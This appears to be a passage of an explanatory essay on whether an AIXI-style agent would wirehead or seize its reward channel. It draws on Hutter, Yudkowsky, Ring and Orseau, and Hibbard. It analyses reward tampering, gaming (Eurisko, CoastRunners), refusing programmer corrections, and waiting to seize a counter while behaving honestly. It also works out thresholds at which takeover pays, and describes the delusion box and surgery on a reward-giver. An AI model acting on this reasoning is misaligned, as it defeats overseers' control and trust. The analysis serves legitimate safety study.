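# Would an AIXI-style agent preserve its reward channel or take control of it?

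## AIXI, its reward input, and the question

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University and Google DeepMind, proposed it in 2000 and described it at length in a 2005 book. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Most such programs learn one game or control one robot. Hutter wanted an agent that would do well in any environment a computer could simulate, without knowing in advance which one it was in.

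People who build reinforcement learners tie the reward to a task they want done, but an agent that plans well enough may find a way to raise the reward without doing the task. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AIXI would do this. They have also asked whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep its reward mechanism or replace it with a more convenient one. AIXI suits the argument because a single equation defines its behaviour, so anyone can check a claim about what it would do against that equation.

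### The loop and the rule

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) describes an agent and an environment that interact only by exchanging actions and percepts. They take turns for *m* cycles, where *m* is the agent's lifetime. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess player, for example, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

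AIXI chooses its action in cycle *k* by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \, [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from now to the end of its life. The expectation covers every program that could be producing the percepts, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The terms are easiest to follow from right to left.

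- $q$ is a computer program, and each program is one hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and a list of actions, $U$ prints a list of percepts.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.
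- The condition under the last sum lets in only the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. The first part of that list is the past, which has already happened, and the rest is one possible future. A program that fails to reproduce the past drops out, and AIXI learns in no other way.
- $[r_k + \ldots + r_m]$ is the total reward in that possible future.
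- The alternating sums and maximums are a search through the future, much like the search of a chess program. Each sum averages over the percepts that the environment might send next, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again.

Ray Solomonoff devised the weighting in the 1960s as a general method for predicting the next item in a sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that the inner sum extends his distribution to include actions. AIXI needs this extension because, unlike a passive predictor, it must make predictions that depend on its own actions.

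Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still match the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the shorter one gets four times the weight. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for going left and 0.4 for going right; the longer one predicts 0 for left and 1 for right. Left is then worth (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.40, and right is worth (4 × 0.4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.52. AIXI goes right, even though the more probable program predicts more reward for left. The real calculation works the same way, but with infinitely many programs and a whole lifetime of steps.

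AIXI is "ideal" in a narrow sense. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI can still do badly in a single environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of two worlds in which the first action decides everything. In one, the first option leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are reversed. No agent that starts in ignorance can do well in both. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, lists two further flaws that other researchers had found by then: AIXI explores too little to become optimal in the long run, and it performs poorly with some choices of the initial weights. These two flaws affect whether AIXI would ever discover a way to control its own reward more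 than they affect what it would do after discovering one.

No computer can run AIXI, because the sum includes every program. Hutter calls the agent limit-computable, which means that a computation can converge on its choice of action, but one may never know that the current answer is final. Researchers still test arguments on AIXI because its mistakes don't come from a lack of computing time or of skill in using its data, and because Genewein and colleagues consider it the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

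### What the rule leaves out

The reward is part of the agent's input. In his earlier article, Hutter describes the environment writing on a tape that the agent reads, with each entry split into a reward and an observation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, similarly defines a percept as a pair consisting of an observation and a reward. AIXI therefore receives the reward through the same channel as observations such as a camera image. The only difference is that the rule adds up the rewards and nothing else.

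The rewards in the square brackets are just numbers, and nothing in the formula ties them to chess, a clean floor or a satisfied owner. Hutter explains that he singled out a reward because humans will be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He states this purpose in the text, but the formula doesn't include it. His later article imagines a robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and a teacher's praise. If the reward were the temperature of the room instead, the formula would be exactly the same.

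Facts about the world enter AIXI's calculation through the programs. A program that predicts chess rewards well may contain something like a chess board, and one that predicts a teacher's praise may contain something like a teacher. But AIXI counts a program only if it prints the right percepts. If two programs of equal length print the same percepts for every possible list of actions, they contribute equally to AIXI's choice, even if a human reader would say that one describes a chess tournament and the other a faulty cable that happens to give the same readings.

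### A sorting machine

In an invented example, an AIXI-style agent controls a machine that separates glass from plastic in a recycling hall. Such an agent plans with a universal or nearly universal model of its environment. Each time an item lands in the right bin, a sensor adds 0.1 to a counter, a memory register that starts every step at 0 and cannot exceed 1. At the end of the step, a wire carries the counter's value to the agent as the reward $r_k$. Seven correctly sorted items in one step give a reward of 0.7, and a thousand steps can give at most 1,000 in total.

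The owner wants sorted rubbish, but the agent's rule refers to $r_k$. The sensor, counter and wire connect the two. In normal operation, the number of sorted items and $r_k$ rise and fall together, up to the counter's limit, so the owner has no reason to ask which one the agent is pursuing. The reward channel is the route by which $r_k$ reaches the agent, although writers use the term for different parts of that route.

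### Four ways for things to change

In AI research, an agent wireheads when it raises its reward signal directly instead of bringing about what its designers meant the signal to measure. The sorting machine would do this by reaching over with its arm and holding the wire at the voltage that stands for 1. The idea dates back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send current through electrodes implanted in their brains. When the electrodes were in certain regions, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, though it brought them no food or other benefit. Science fiction later called a person with such an implant a "wirehead", and AI researchers borrowed the term.

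Reward tampering means changing the process that produces reward. That process includes the reward function (the rule that turns events into a number), the function's inputs, and the feedback people use to set the function. Examples include reprogramming the counter to add 1 per item, taping a photograph of falling bottles over the sensor, and talking a technician into a more generous setting. Most wireheading is also tampering, but not all tampering is wireheading. A machine that wipes dust off the sensor's lens is tampering under this definition, because it changes an input to its reward function, but the change makes its reward more accurate.

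Reward gaming exploits a badly chosen reward function and leaves the machinery intact. Suppose the machine smashes a bottle into ten pieces, drops each piece into the glass bin, and collects a full 1.0 for one bottle. The sensor and the counter work as designed, and the fault lies in a rule that rewards each piece. Trained systems have done this for years. In 2016, an OpenAI program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle through the same three targets, which scored more points than finishing the race. Writers use the looser term "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering.

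Self-modification is any action that changes the agent's own later policy (its way of choosing actions), its goal or its code. It need not affect the reward, since an agent might rewrite its planner merely to run faster. Self-modification is easy to confuse with wireheading. AIXIjs, the software Aslanides wrote to run scaled-down relatives of AIXI in a web browser, includes a grid world with a tile labelled "self-modification". The simulated agent searches in the normal way for a tile that dispenses reward until the self-modification tile comes within the six steps it plans ahead. It then goes straight to that tile, and from then on every percept carries the maximum reward. By the definitions above, this is wireheading, because the change Aslanides describes is to the percepts. The run illustrates what a reward maximiser does with a shortcut it can foresee, but it gives no evidence on how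 often such shortcuts would turn up, since Aslanides put this one in the grid himself.

### Two questions in one

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* traces the discussion back to Hutter himself. In 2003 Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents could increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He thought that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly if there were no humans to manipulate and the reward served the agent's survival. But he expected it to hold back because the hack would be unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and he compared this to how many people avoid hard drugs. In 2012 he again guessed that the agent would not do it ("likely no"), because it would die and its long-term reward would be small, and he referred readers to newer work for a different view.

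The comparison with drugs depends heavily on the addict dying. An addict may neglect food and fall ill, but a sorting machine that holds its reward wire at 1 might run undisturbed for as long as somebody pays for its electricity. In that case, Hutter's reason for restraint does not apply to the machine.

Asking whether an agent would "preserve its reward channel" raises two questions. The first is whether the agent keeps its formal goal and continues to choose actions by the sum of the numbers on its reward input. The second is whether that goal keeps its intended referent, the thing in the world that the designers meant the numbers to represent. In the recycling hall, the formal goal is a high sum of $r_k$, and the intended referent is glass and plastic in the right bins.

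A machine can keep its formal goal but stop serving its owner's purpose, or the reverse. If it holds the wire at 1, it still pursues the same sum as before, and does so very well, but the sum no longer depends on how the glass and plastic are sorted. If it instead rewrites its code to value correctly sorted items and ignore the wire, it has abandoned its formal goal but still pursues what its owner cared about.

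Hutter's definition of AIXI almost immediately implies that the agent keeps its formal goal. The later maximums in the formula are AIXI's future choices, and the same sum of rewards scores them. AIXI's actions cannot change this rule, because the formula places the agent outside the world that the programs describe. AIXI would therefore keep its formal goal whatever happened in the recycling hall, even if it never sorted another bottle.

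## What "the reward channel" can refer to

The owner of the recycling hall might try to close this gap by requiring the machine to preserve its reward channel. This requirement is ambiguous because the signal passes through several places on its way from the bins to the machine's decisions, and people could reasonably call any of them the reward channel.

### From the bins to the planner

Suppose that seven items land in the right bins during step *k*. The signal then travels like this:

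- Seven pieces of glass and plastic lie in the right bins.
- The sensor above the bins sends out seven pulses.
- The counter, at memory address 40, rises from 0 to 0.7.
- The voltage on the wire goes to 3.5 volts, on a scale where 5 volts stands for 1.
- An input circuit turns the voltage back into a number, so the percept for step *k* contains $r_k = 0.7$.
- The machine's program stores 0.7 in a variable labelled "reward", and the planner, the part of the program that chooses actions, reads that variable.

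Hutter's formula for AIXI contains $r_k$ but no program that stores it, so only an approximation to AIXI running on real hardware would need a variable to hold the reward.

These six links stop matching only when something interferes between two of them. With a photograph taped over the sensor, the pulses no longer track the items. A command that writes to address 40 changes the counter without a pulse, and a battery clipped to the wire changes the voltage without changing the counter. An engineer who encases the wire in steel protects the reward channel in one sense but leaves it open to interference in the others.

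The same difficulty arises in the philosophy of perception. Light from a dog produces a pattern on the retina, and the pattern produces a belief. It isn't obvious why the belief is about the dog and not the retinal pattern, which is the nearer cause. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem. A theory of what beliefs are about has to identify the right link in a chain of causes. AIXI's formula specifies $r_k$ as the link, but the owner would choose a different one.

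*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal for designing AI that benefits people, disputes the broader claim that any mind will come to value its indicator of success, such as a "pleasure counter", above success itself. Yudkowsky argues that a mind which confused the indicator with success should go on to confuse its belief about the indicator with the indicator itself, and he sees no point at which this would end. That is a reasonable reply to a claim about all minds, but AIXI's goal was a number from the start, so the reply doesn't help with AIXI.

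### Three rules and four changes

A reward-channel invariant is a condition on what counts as reward that the designers want to stay true through everything the machine does, including changes to itself. The owner could write one in at least three ways:

1. The sum rule: the machine always chooses the action with the highest expected sum of $r_k$.
2. The address rule: the number that the machine adds up as reward is always the value stored at address 40.
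3. The sensor rule: the number that the machine adds up as reward is always the counter's value, and it counts only while the sorting sensor (the device now mounted above the bins) drives the counter.

The machine might write 1 to the counter at every step, whatever the sensor does. It might connect the reward wire to a different register, which always holds 1. It might move the label "reward" from the variable that stores $r_k$ to a new variable that it has set to 1. Or the operators might notice that the sensor misses clear glass and replace it with a better one. The owner would welcome the new sensor and object to the other three changes.

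In the table, a rule permits a change if a machine that followed the rule before the change still follows it afterwards.

| Change | Would the owner accept it? | Sum rule | Address rule | Sensor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine writes to the counter | No | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| The machine connects the wire to another register | No | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| The machine moves the label "reward" to a new variable | No | Permits if the program finds $r_k$ by its label | Forbids | Forbids |
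| The operators replace a faulty sensor with a better one | Yes | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

The machine can write to the counter or move the wire and still follow the sum rule, because it still chooses actions by the numbers that arrive. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formally treats agents with this kind of control over their own inputs. It is less clear whether moving the label breaks the rule. If $r_k$ means the number that arrives on the input, a planner that reads a different variable has stopped following the rule. But a program usually finds a variable by its name, so if the machine checks the rule by looking up whatever is labeled "reward", it will find the new variable and the rule will appear to hold.

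The address rule blocks the new wiring and the new label, because both would make the planner add up a number from somewhere other than address 40. It allows writing to the counter, because it places no condition on how the value got there. The rule matches the owner's judgment on three of the four changes, but that count depends partly on the choice of examples. If technicians moved the counter to a new memory chip with different addresses, the rule would forbid that harmless repair. If the owner had instead specified the address of the variable labelled "reward", the rule would have permitted the new wiring as well.

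The sensor rule blocks everything in the table that the owner objects to, but it also forbids the new sensor, because the rule refers to the original device. A machine that enforced the rule strictly would refuse the repair and continue to miss clear glass. The rule would still allow the photograph, because the original sensor drives the counter even when pointed at a picture.

The owner could loosen the rule to cover any sensor that the operators install. This would allow the repair, but the machine would need some way to tell who had installed a sensor, such as checking for a signed work order. If the machine could forge a work order, it could install a sensor of its own choosing.

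### From a formal test to an unintended cause

The problem with the work order is an instance of a more general argument:

1. A machine enforces an invariant by running a formal test, a procedure that returns "pass" or "fail".
2. The test can mention only features that the machine's formalism can express, such as values, addresses, labels and signatures.
3. More than one cause can produce those features.
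4. Therefore, a cause that the designers did not intend can pass the test.

The conclusion leaves open whether the machine could bring about the unintended cause, whether it would discover how, and whether it would have any reason to.

The premises have limits too. Some invariants don't depend on a test. If the owner locked the counter in a steel box, the strength of the box would matter more than any check the machine runs. AIXI follows the sum rule by definition, without checking anything. The restriction to expressible features also loosens as the formalism gets richer. A machine with a utility function over a model of the hall could have a goal defined in terms of bottles and bins, although someone would still have to ensure that the model's "bottles" corresponded to real ones.

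The number of causes that can produce a feature varies widely. Suppose the sensor adds to each pulse a cryptographic signature that only a holder of its secret key can produce, and the machine rejects any reward without valid signatures. This would rule out most of the unintended causes, including writing 1 to the counter and clipping a battery to the wire. Stealing the key would still work. The signature also wouldn't rule out causes outside the sensor, such as the photograph, because the sensor would sign a pulse for a picture of a bottle just as it would for a bottle.

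Something like this happened in Eurisko, an early AI program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by how valuable they were. Yudkowsky quotes a 1983 account by its creator, Douglas Lenat, of one of the first rules the program invented. The rule's score rose almost to the maximum, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. They eventually found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, which Lenat had meant to show which rules had contributed.

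Further checks were not much use, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any new checks. Lenat's team put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it. Eurisko was a simple program and stumbled on this exploit without planning it, so the case is little evidence of how often a capable planner would do the same. It does confirm that all the premises can be true of a real program. Yudkowsky expects sealing off the goal system to work in the early stages of a more advanced AI too, but he does not consider it a viable long-term solution.

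### Checking the signal's history

One objection is that the test could also check the signal's causal history. Many processes can put 0.7 in a register, but far fewer do so through seven bottles, a sensor and seven pulses. If the machine accepted only numbers with the right history, it would gain nothing by writing to the counter.

Yudkowsky's proposal applies a similar idea to changes in an AI's goals. Under what he calls causal validity semantics, an AI would judge such a change partly by its causes. It could accept a future version of itself with different goals if the causes of the difference were valid, but not if they were extraneous, and he classes wireheading as extraneous. His rough guide is to be suspicious whenever details of how a goal system is implemented affect what the goals are. In the recycling hall, the fact that address 40 is writable would be such a detail.

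To apply this kind of test to rewards, the machine would need a record of each signal's history that it could not alter. Otherwise it could fake the history along with the number. Yudkowsky describes a very secure record of an AI's development, a "flight recorder" that would store all the data going into the AI on media that nobody can rewrite. It would tap the data upstream of anything the AI controls. A full verification would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it began. People would also have to search the record for hidden content with tools that the AI had never touched. He thought only very well-funded projects could afford this.

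The owner might settle for a second camera with its own storage. But the camera would record patterns of light, and a convincing fake bottle could produce the same pattern as a real one. So the argument from the formal test applies to the record too, although building fake bottles is harder than changing a register.

The machine would also have to represent causes. A log of register values records that a pulse came before a change in the counter, but not whether the pulse caused it. The test would need a model that can predict, for example, whether the counter would still have risen if the bottle had missed the bin.

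Someone would then have to decide which histories are acceptable. One technician might wipe the lens, another might recalibrate the counter after a fault, and a third might set it to a more generous value because the machine persuaded him to. All three actions become part of the history of later readings, but the owner would accept only the first two. To distinguish the recalibration from the generous setting, the test would have to consider why each technician acted, which is much harder to record than a voltage.

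The objection is still strong. A history test would exclude many causes that a test of values would allow, and it might be good enough in practice if the recorder were well beyond the machine's reach. But part of the protection would then come from the recorder's location, and which histories are acceptable would still depend on what the owner meant by sorting.

### Treating the signal as evidence

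Each of the three rules identifies reward with something in the machine or its wiring. In Yudkowsky's account of external reference, by contrast, the content of a goal is a hypothesis about something outside the system. He describes three ways an AI that can reason about itself might represent the goal of "Friendliness", his term for behaviour that benefits people and doesn't harm them.

- It could represent the goal by a label, as whatever is stored under a concept with a certain name. The AI could then replace the stored content with something easier to achieve, and its statement of the goal would stay the same. Yudkowsky identifies this as a wireheading error. The sum rule has the same weakness if the program finds $r_k$ by its label.
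- It could represent the goal by a fixed description, such as a list that includes fulfilling requests. Replacing the description would no longer help, because the AI would judge the replacement by the description it has now. But it would judge corrections in the same way. If it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one, it predicts that refusing will fulfil all three current goals and that agreeing will fulfil only two, so it refuses. The sensor rule blocks the new sensor for a similar reason.
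- It could represent the goal as something external, to which its current description is only an approximation. A correction from the programmers is then information about the goal, and the AI has a reason to accept it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third approach with 100,000 possible worlds. Some action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, and the programmers call it Friendly in 72,000 of those. X is not Friendly in the other 10,000, but the programmers mistakenly call it Friendly in 100. If the AI hears them call X Friendly, 72,100 worlds remain possible, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them. The AI's confidence that X is Friendly therefore rises from 90% to 99.86%. The programmers' statement is strong evidence that X is Friendly, but it doesn't make X Friendly by definition.

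The same arithmetic can be applied to the counter. Suppose the sorting machine thinks there is an 80% chance that an item landed in the right bin. It expects the counter to rise in 95% of the cases where the item did and in 5% of the cases where it didn't. When the counter rises, the probability that the item is in the right bin becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.987.$$

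If the machine raises the counter itself, the rise is certain wherever the item went, so 0.95 and 0.05 both become 1 and the probability stays at 0.8. The machine gains nothing by writing to the counter, because it has learned nothing about the item and sorted no more glass. A better sensor would help it choose better actions later.

Yudkowsky uses uncertainty in a similar way to explain why an AI would stay open to correction. In his example, a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of its goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, so the plan has an 81% chance of meeting the real goal. If the AI cut itself off from further information, the description would be harder to correct.

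In principle, a machine built this way would agree with the owner on all four changes in the table. But this depends on its model of how the counter relates to the bins. If the model treated every rise in the counter as proof of a sorted item, even when the machine had written to the counter directly, then doing so would look as good as sorting. Yudkowsky warns that unless designers define such a system very carefully, its highest goals will probably be "mere proxies for whichever events or signals can adjust the supergoals", and it will fail as before. He adds that a system can attach adjustable numbers to its goals and call them probabilities without having any external reference.

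Yudkowsky also admits that the approach is circular. The AI takes its programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness because the programmers have told it that they know what Friendliness is. He considers this circularity real and irreducible but not fatal. He supports the approach with worked examples, not experiments on a running system. Whether a machine could learn a suitable model from data remains a separate question.

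Philosophers have found it hard to make precise the idea that a signal stands for whatever normally causes it, even for human thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, such theories start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. However, a fox in poor light can cause the same thought. In 1984 Jerry Fodor raised what became known as the disjunction problem, which is to explain why the thought means "dog", which makes the fox a mistake, and not "dog or fox", which makes the thought true. Similarly, a rise in the counter might mean "sorted item" or "sorted item or photograph of one", and on the second reading the photograph causes no error. Fred Dretske answered that the meaning is fixed during a training period, when a teacher makes sure that only real dogs trigger the thought. Fodor objected that a fox would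 have triggered it during training too, so the training fits "dog or fox" equally well unless we appeal to what the teacher intended. He proposed instead that foxes cause the thought only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. This proposal handles the photograph fairly well, since the photograph works only because the sensor responds to bottles, but it handles writing to the counter badly, since that would work even if the sensor had never responded to anything. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa made a parallel objection in 1994 about electrodes that trigger thoughts directly in the brain. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them, and found none that could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. That result does not cover theories that draw on other information, but the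 encyclopedia reports no generally accepted solution among those either.

The owner has one advantage over these philosophers, who can't appeal to the teacher's intentions because they want to explain how thoughts get their meaning without assuming that anybody already means anything. She can say that she wanted sorted glass and plastic and that the photograph doesn't count. But the machine receives her intention only through what she says, the buttons she presses and the sensors she installs, and each of those signals can also have a cause she didn't intend.

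## Whether AIXI has reason to take over the counter

Many causes can put a 1 in the counter, but this matters only if the machine has a reason to bring about one of the wrong ones. Plain AIXI compares the total reward it expects from sorting with the total it expects from trying to take over the counter, and chooses the option with the higher total.

### What AIXI can and cannot change

AIXI has no action that redefines reward. In the 2003 version of the model, Hutter gives the agent and the environment each a work tape that the other cannot reach, so no action can make a 0.6 count as a 1. If the sorting machine announced over a loudspeaker that it would now count every step as a success, it would still receive whatever reward $r_k$ the environment sent next.

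The machine can act so that high numbers arrive. Its actions are motor commands, such as moving the arm ten centimetres to the left, so its list of actions includes neither "sort a bottle" nor "write to the counter". Some sequences of commands put a bottle in the glass bin and add 0.1 to the counter, while others put the gripper on the counter's circuit board and set the counter to 1. AIXI rates both kinds by the rewards that its surviving programs print afterwards, and the formula has no term that favours the first kind.

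### The price of an attempt

Suppose that the machine has *m* steps left, that honest sorting earns it 0.6 a step, and that it believes the counter determines its reward. Trying to take over the counter takes 10 steps, during which the machine sorts nothing and so earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, in which case the machine earns 1 at every remaining step. The probability *p* is the machine's own estimate, which AIXI would get by summing the weights of the programs in which the attempt works.

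What happens after a failure makes a large difference. Suppose first that the operators notice and shut the machine down for good, so that it earns 0 from then on. Sorting is worth $0.6m$ and the attempt is worth $p(m-10)$, so the attempt wins when

$$p > \frac{0.6m}{m-10}.$$

Now suppose that a failed attempt costs only the 10 steps, after which the machine goes back to sorting. The attempt is then worth $(m-10)(p + 0.6(1-p))$, and it beats $0.6m$ when

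$$p > \frac{15}{m-10}.$$

| Steps left | Needed *p* if failure means shutdown | Needed *p* if failure means a return to sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | never worth it | never worth it |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 0.606 | 0.015 |

With 20 steps left, taking over the counter would earn AIXI a reward of only 10 even if it were certain to succeed, while sorting would earn 12. The break-even point is 25 steps, and with fewer left AIXI leaves the counter alone whatever its chances of success. With 1,000 steps left, a machine that risks shutdown needs better than even odds to make the attempt worthwhile, but one that risks only lost time should try even if its chance of success is one in 60.

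### What moves the threshold

Suppose honest sorting earns $h$ a step, the attempt takes $c$ steps, and the machine plans $m$ steps ahead. It will try to take over the counter if its probability of success, $p$, is above $hm/(m-c)$ when failure means shutdown, or above $hc/((1-h)(m-c))$ when it doesn't. A longer horizon lowers both thresholds because the reward lost during the attempt is spread over more steps. The first threshold never falls below $h$, but the second falls towards zero. A short horizon protects only against attempts that are slow to pay off. With $h = 0.6$, a machine that could reach the counter in one step and planned just 5 steps ahead would try at $p$ above 0.75 if it risked shutdown, and above 0.375 if it didn't.

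The shortfall of honest reward matters just as much. Over 1,000 steps, a machine that earns 0.9 a step needs a *p* of 0.909 in the shutdown case and 0.091 in the other. One that earns 0.1 a step needs only 0.101 and 0.001. A machine that earns 1 at every step has nothing to gain from taking over the counter. To achieve that, the owner would have to supply ten sortable items at every step, and the machine would have to sort all of them correctly. Harder jobs leave a larger shortfall, which is a problem because people want capable machines mostly for hard jobs.

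The probability *p* can rise while everything else in the calculation stays the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an AI system to a bear cub whose trainers reward it with fish. The training may work until the cub is an adult grizzly that understands its own strength. It can then take the fish from the trainer's hand, even though it likes fish no more than it did before.

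A machine that expects *p* to rise also has a reason to wait. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, failure means shutdown, and its chance of success is 0.7 now but will be 0.9 after 100 more steps of sorting. Trying at once is worth 0.7 × 990 = 693. Sorting for 100 steps and then trying is worth 60 + 0.9 × 890 = 861, so the machine sorts first. During those 100 steps, its record would look exactly like that of a machine that was never going to touch the counter, and the owner could learn little from it.

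If a failed attempt were penalized with a reward of −1 instead of 0 at every remaining step, the threshold at 1,000 steps would rise from 0.606 to about 0.803. Operators can also act after a success. If they discover the rewired counter and shut the machine down, even an attempt that is sure to succeed beats sorting only if the high reward lasts for more than 600 of the 1,000 steps. If they repair the counter and let the machine go back to work, it needs to last for more than 15. Hutter's comparison with hard drugs amounts to a prediction that this period of high reward would be short.

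*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the case for a takeover without stating these conditions. It imagines programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, and argues that AIXI would try to take control of the button because that earns more reward than figuring out what the programmers want. This is true over a long horizon with decent odds of success, but not for a machine that has only 20 steps left or expects to fail and be switched off.

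The agent could also target the person who gives the rewards. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that a person rewards for helpful work. The AI performs brain surgery on the person, who then rewards it whether or not it helps. The calculation is the same as for the counter, but with different values for the cost, the odds and the penalty.

### The delusion box

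In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized the problem using an agent patterned on AIXI. They divided its environment into an inner environment and what they call a delusion box. The inner environment produces observations in the ordinary way, and each one passes through the box, which can replace it with something else before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, a command to the inner environment and a program $d$ for the box. If the inner environment sends $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, $d$ passes everything through unchanged. In the recycling hall, the box would be a programmable plug on the cable that carries both the reward and the camera picture.

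Two assumptions make the box unusually attractive. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nobody in the hall can read it to find out what the agent is doing. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box as probable as their argument requires. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" and give proofs where they can.

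They compare four agents, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weight the future.

**The reward-seeking agent** adds up rewards between 0 and 1, as AIXI does. It programs the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. On a per-step scale, using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because Ring and Orseau generously allow honest behaviour a full reward of 1 in every world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

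$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an honest reward of 0.6, the threshold is 0.714. If honest behaviour also earned 0.6 in the worlds without a box, the threshold would be 0.6. The shutdown threshold also ends up at 0.6 over a very long horizon.

**The goal-seeking agent** has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy a stated goal, such as a camera picture of full bins. Every step of delay halves that utility. If the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal has length $s$, and satisfying it without the box takes $l$ steps, the agent will use the box once the probability $P$ exceeds $2^{s-l}$. For $s = 3$ and $l = 10$, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

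The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world, it makes many wrong predictions before it has learned how that world works. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning exactly which world lies behind it. Once it believes in the box, it programs the box to show it a sequence it can predict perfectly and stops looking at the world.

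**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. A sequence it wrote itself can't rule out any hypothesis about what lies behind the box, so the agent has no reason to keep producing such sequences. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau acknowledge that the reward-seeker's behaviour follows trivially. The agents give up nothing by operating the box, nobody can punish them for using it, and they can't die, so they "have nothing to lose". In the sorting example's terms, the cost and the penalty are close to zero, so only the odds matter. In the second half of the paper, the agents do have something to lose, because the environment can access their code.

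The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are the more informative cases because they use the box even though neither has a reward wire to tamper with. Each still judges success by what arrives at its input, so the owner would not solve her problem by replacing the reward signal with a goal about camera pictures. These two agents have to overwrite their observations and so blind themselves, which Ring and Orseau think makes them more like human drug users. The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the picture alone, so a sorting machine of this kind would still see everything that happened in the hall, including a technician coming to unplug it.

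Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general AI, because it alone behaves as intended. But a knowledge-seeking agent that avoids the box would still have no particular reason to sort glass. Some knowledge-seekers also get stuck on noise. Aslanides ran three kinds in AIXIjs, his browser software, and the two that look for unpredictable observations found the one noisy tile in the grid and stayed on it. The third, which measures how much it has learned about the environment, kept exploring.

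### The tile and the rat

The size of the reward explains why the simulated agent in AIXIjs went straight to the self-modification tile. Aslanides set the reward after the tile to the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that reward would be worth ten million per step in expectation, and the agent faced no comparable penalty. It had never stepped on the tile, so its model of the grid must already have included what the tile does.

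The run therefore demonstrates one extreme of the calculation, where the shortfall is enormous and the attempt takes a few steps. Only the horizon holds the agent back, and only until the tile comes into view. Aslanides himself writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser. A tile that gave slightly more reward than the ordinary dispenser, and that sometimes ended the game, would have been a harder test.

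Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares an agent using a delusion box to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. He finds the analogy precise for a reward-seeking agent, because the rat's action sent current to the reward centre of its brain and the agent's action makes the box raise the reward the agent observes. The analogy can't be exact for agents without a reward signal, since they have nothing that corresponds to the electrode, but Hibbard considers the delusion box a natural way to extend the idea to them.

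He then explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He cares about those things now, so he counts the change as a loss. In Hutter's comparison with drugs, the user instead abstains because the long-term reward is low. A person can have both reasons, but AIXI can have only Hutter's, because reward is the only thing its formula maximizes. If a drug gave AIXI high reward for the rest of its life and had no other effect on $r_k$, AIXI would not abstain for Hibbard's reason.

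### "Change the input wires"

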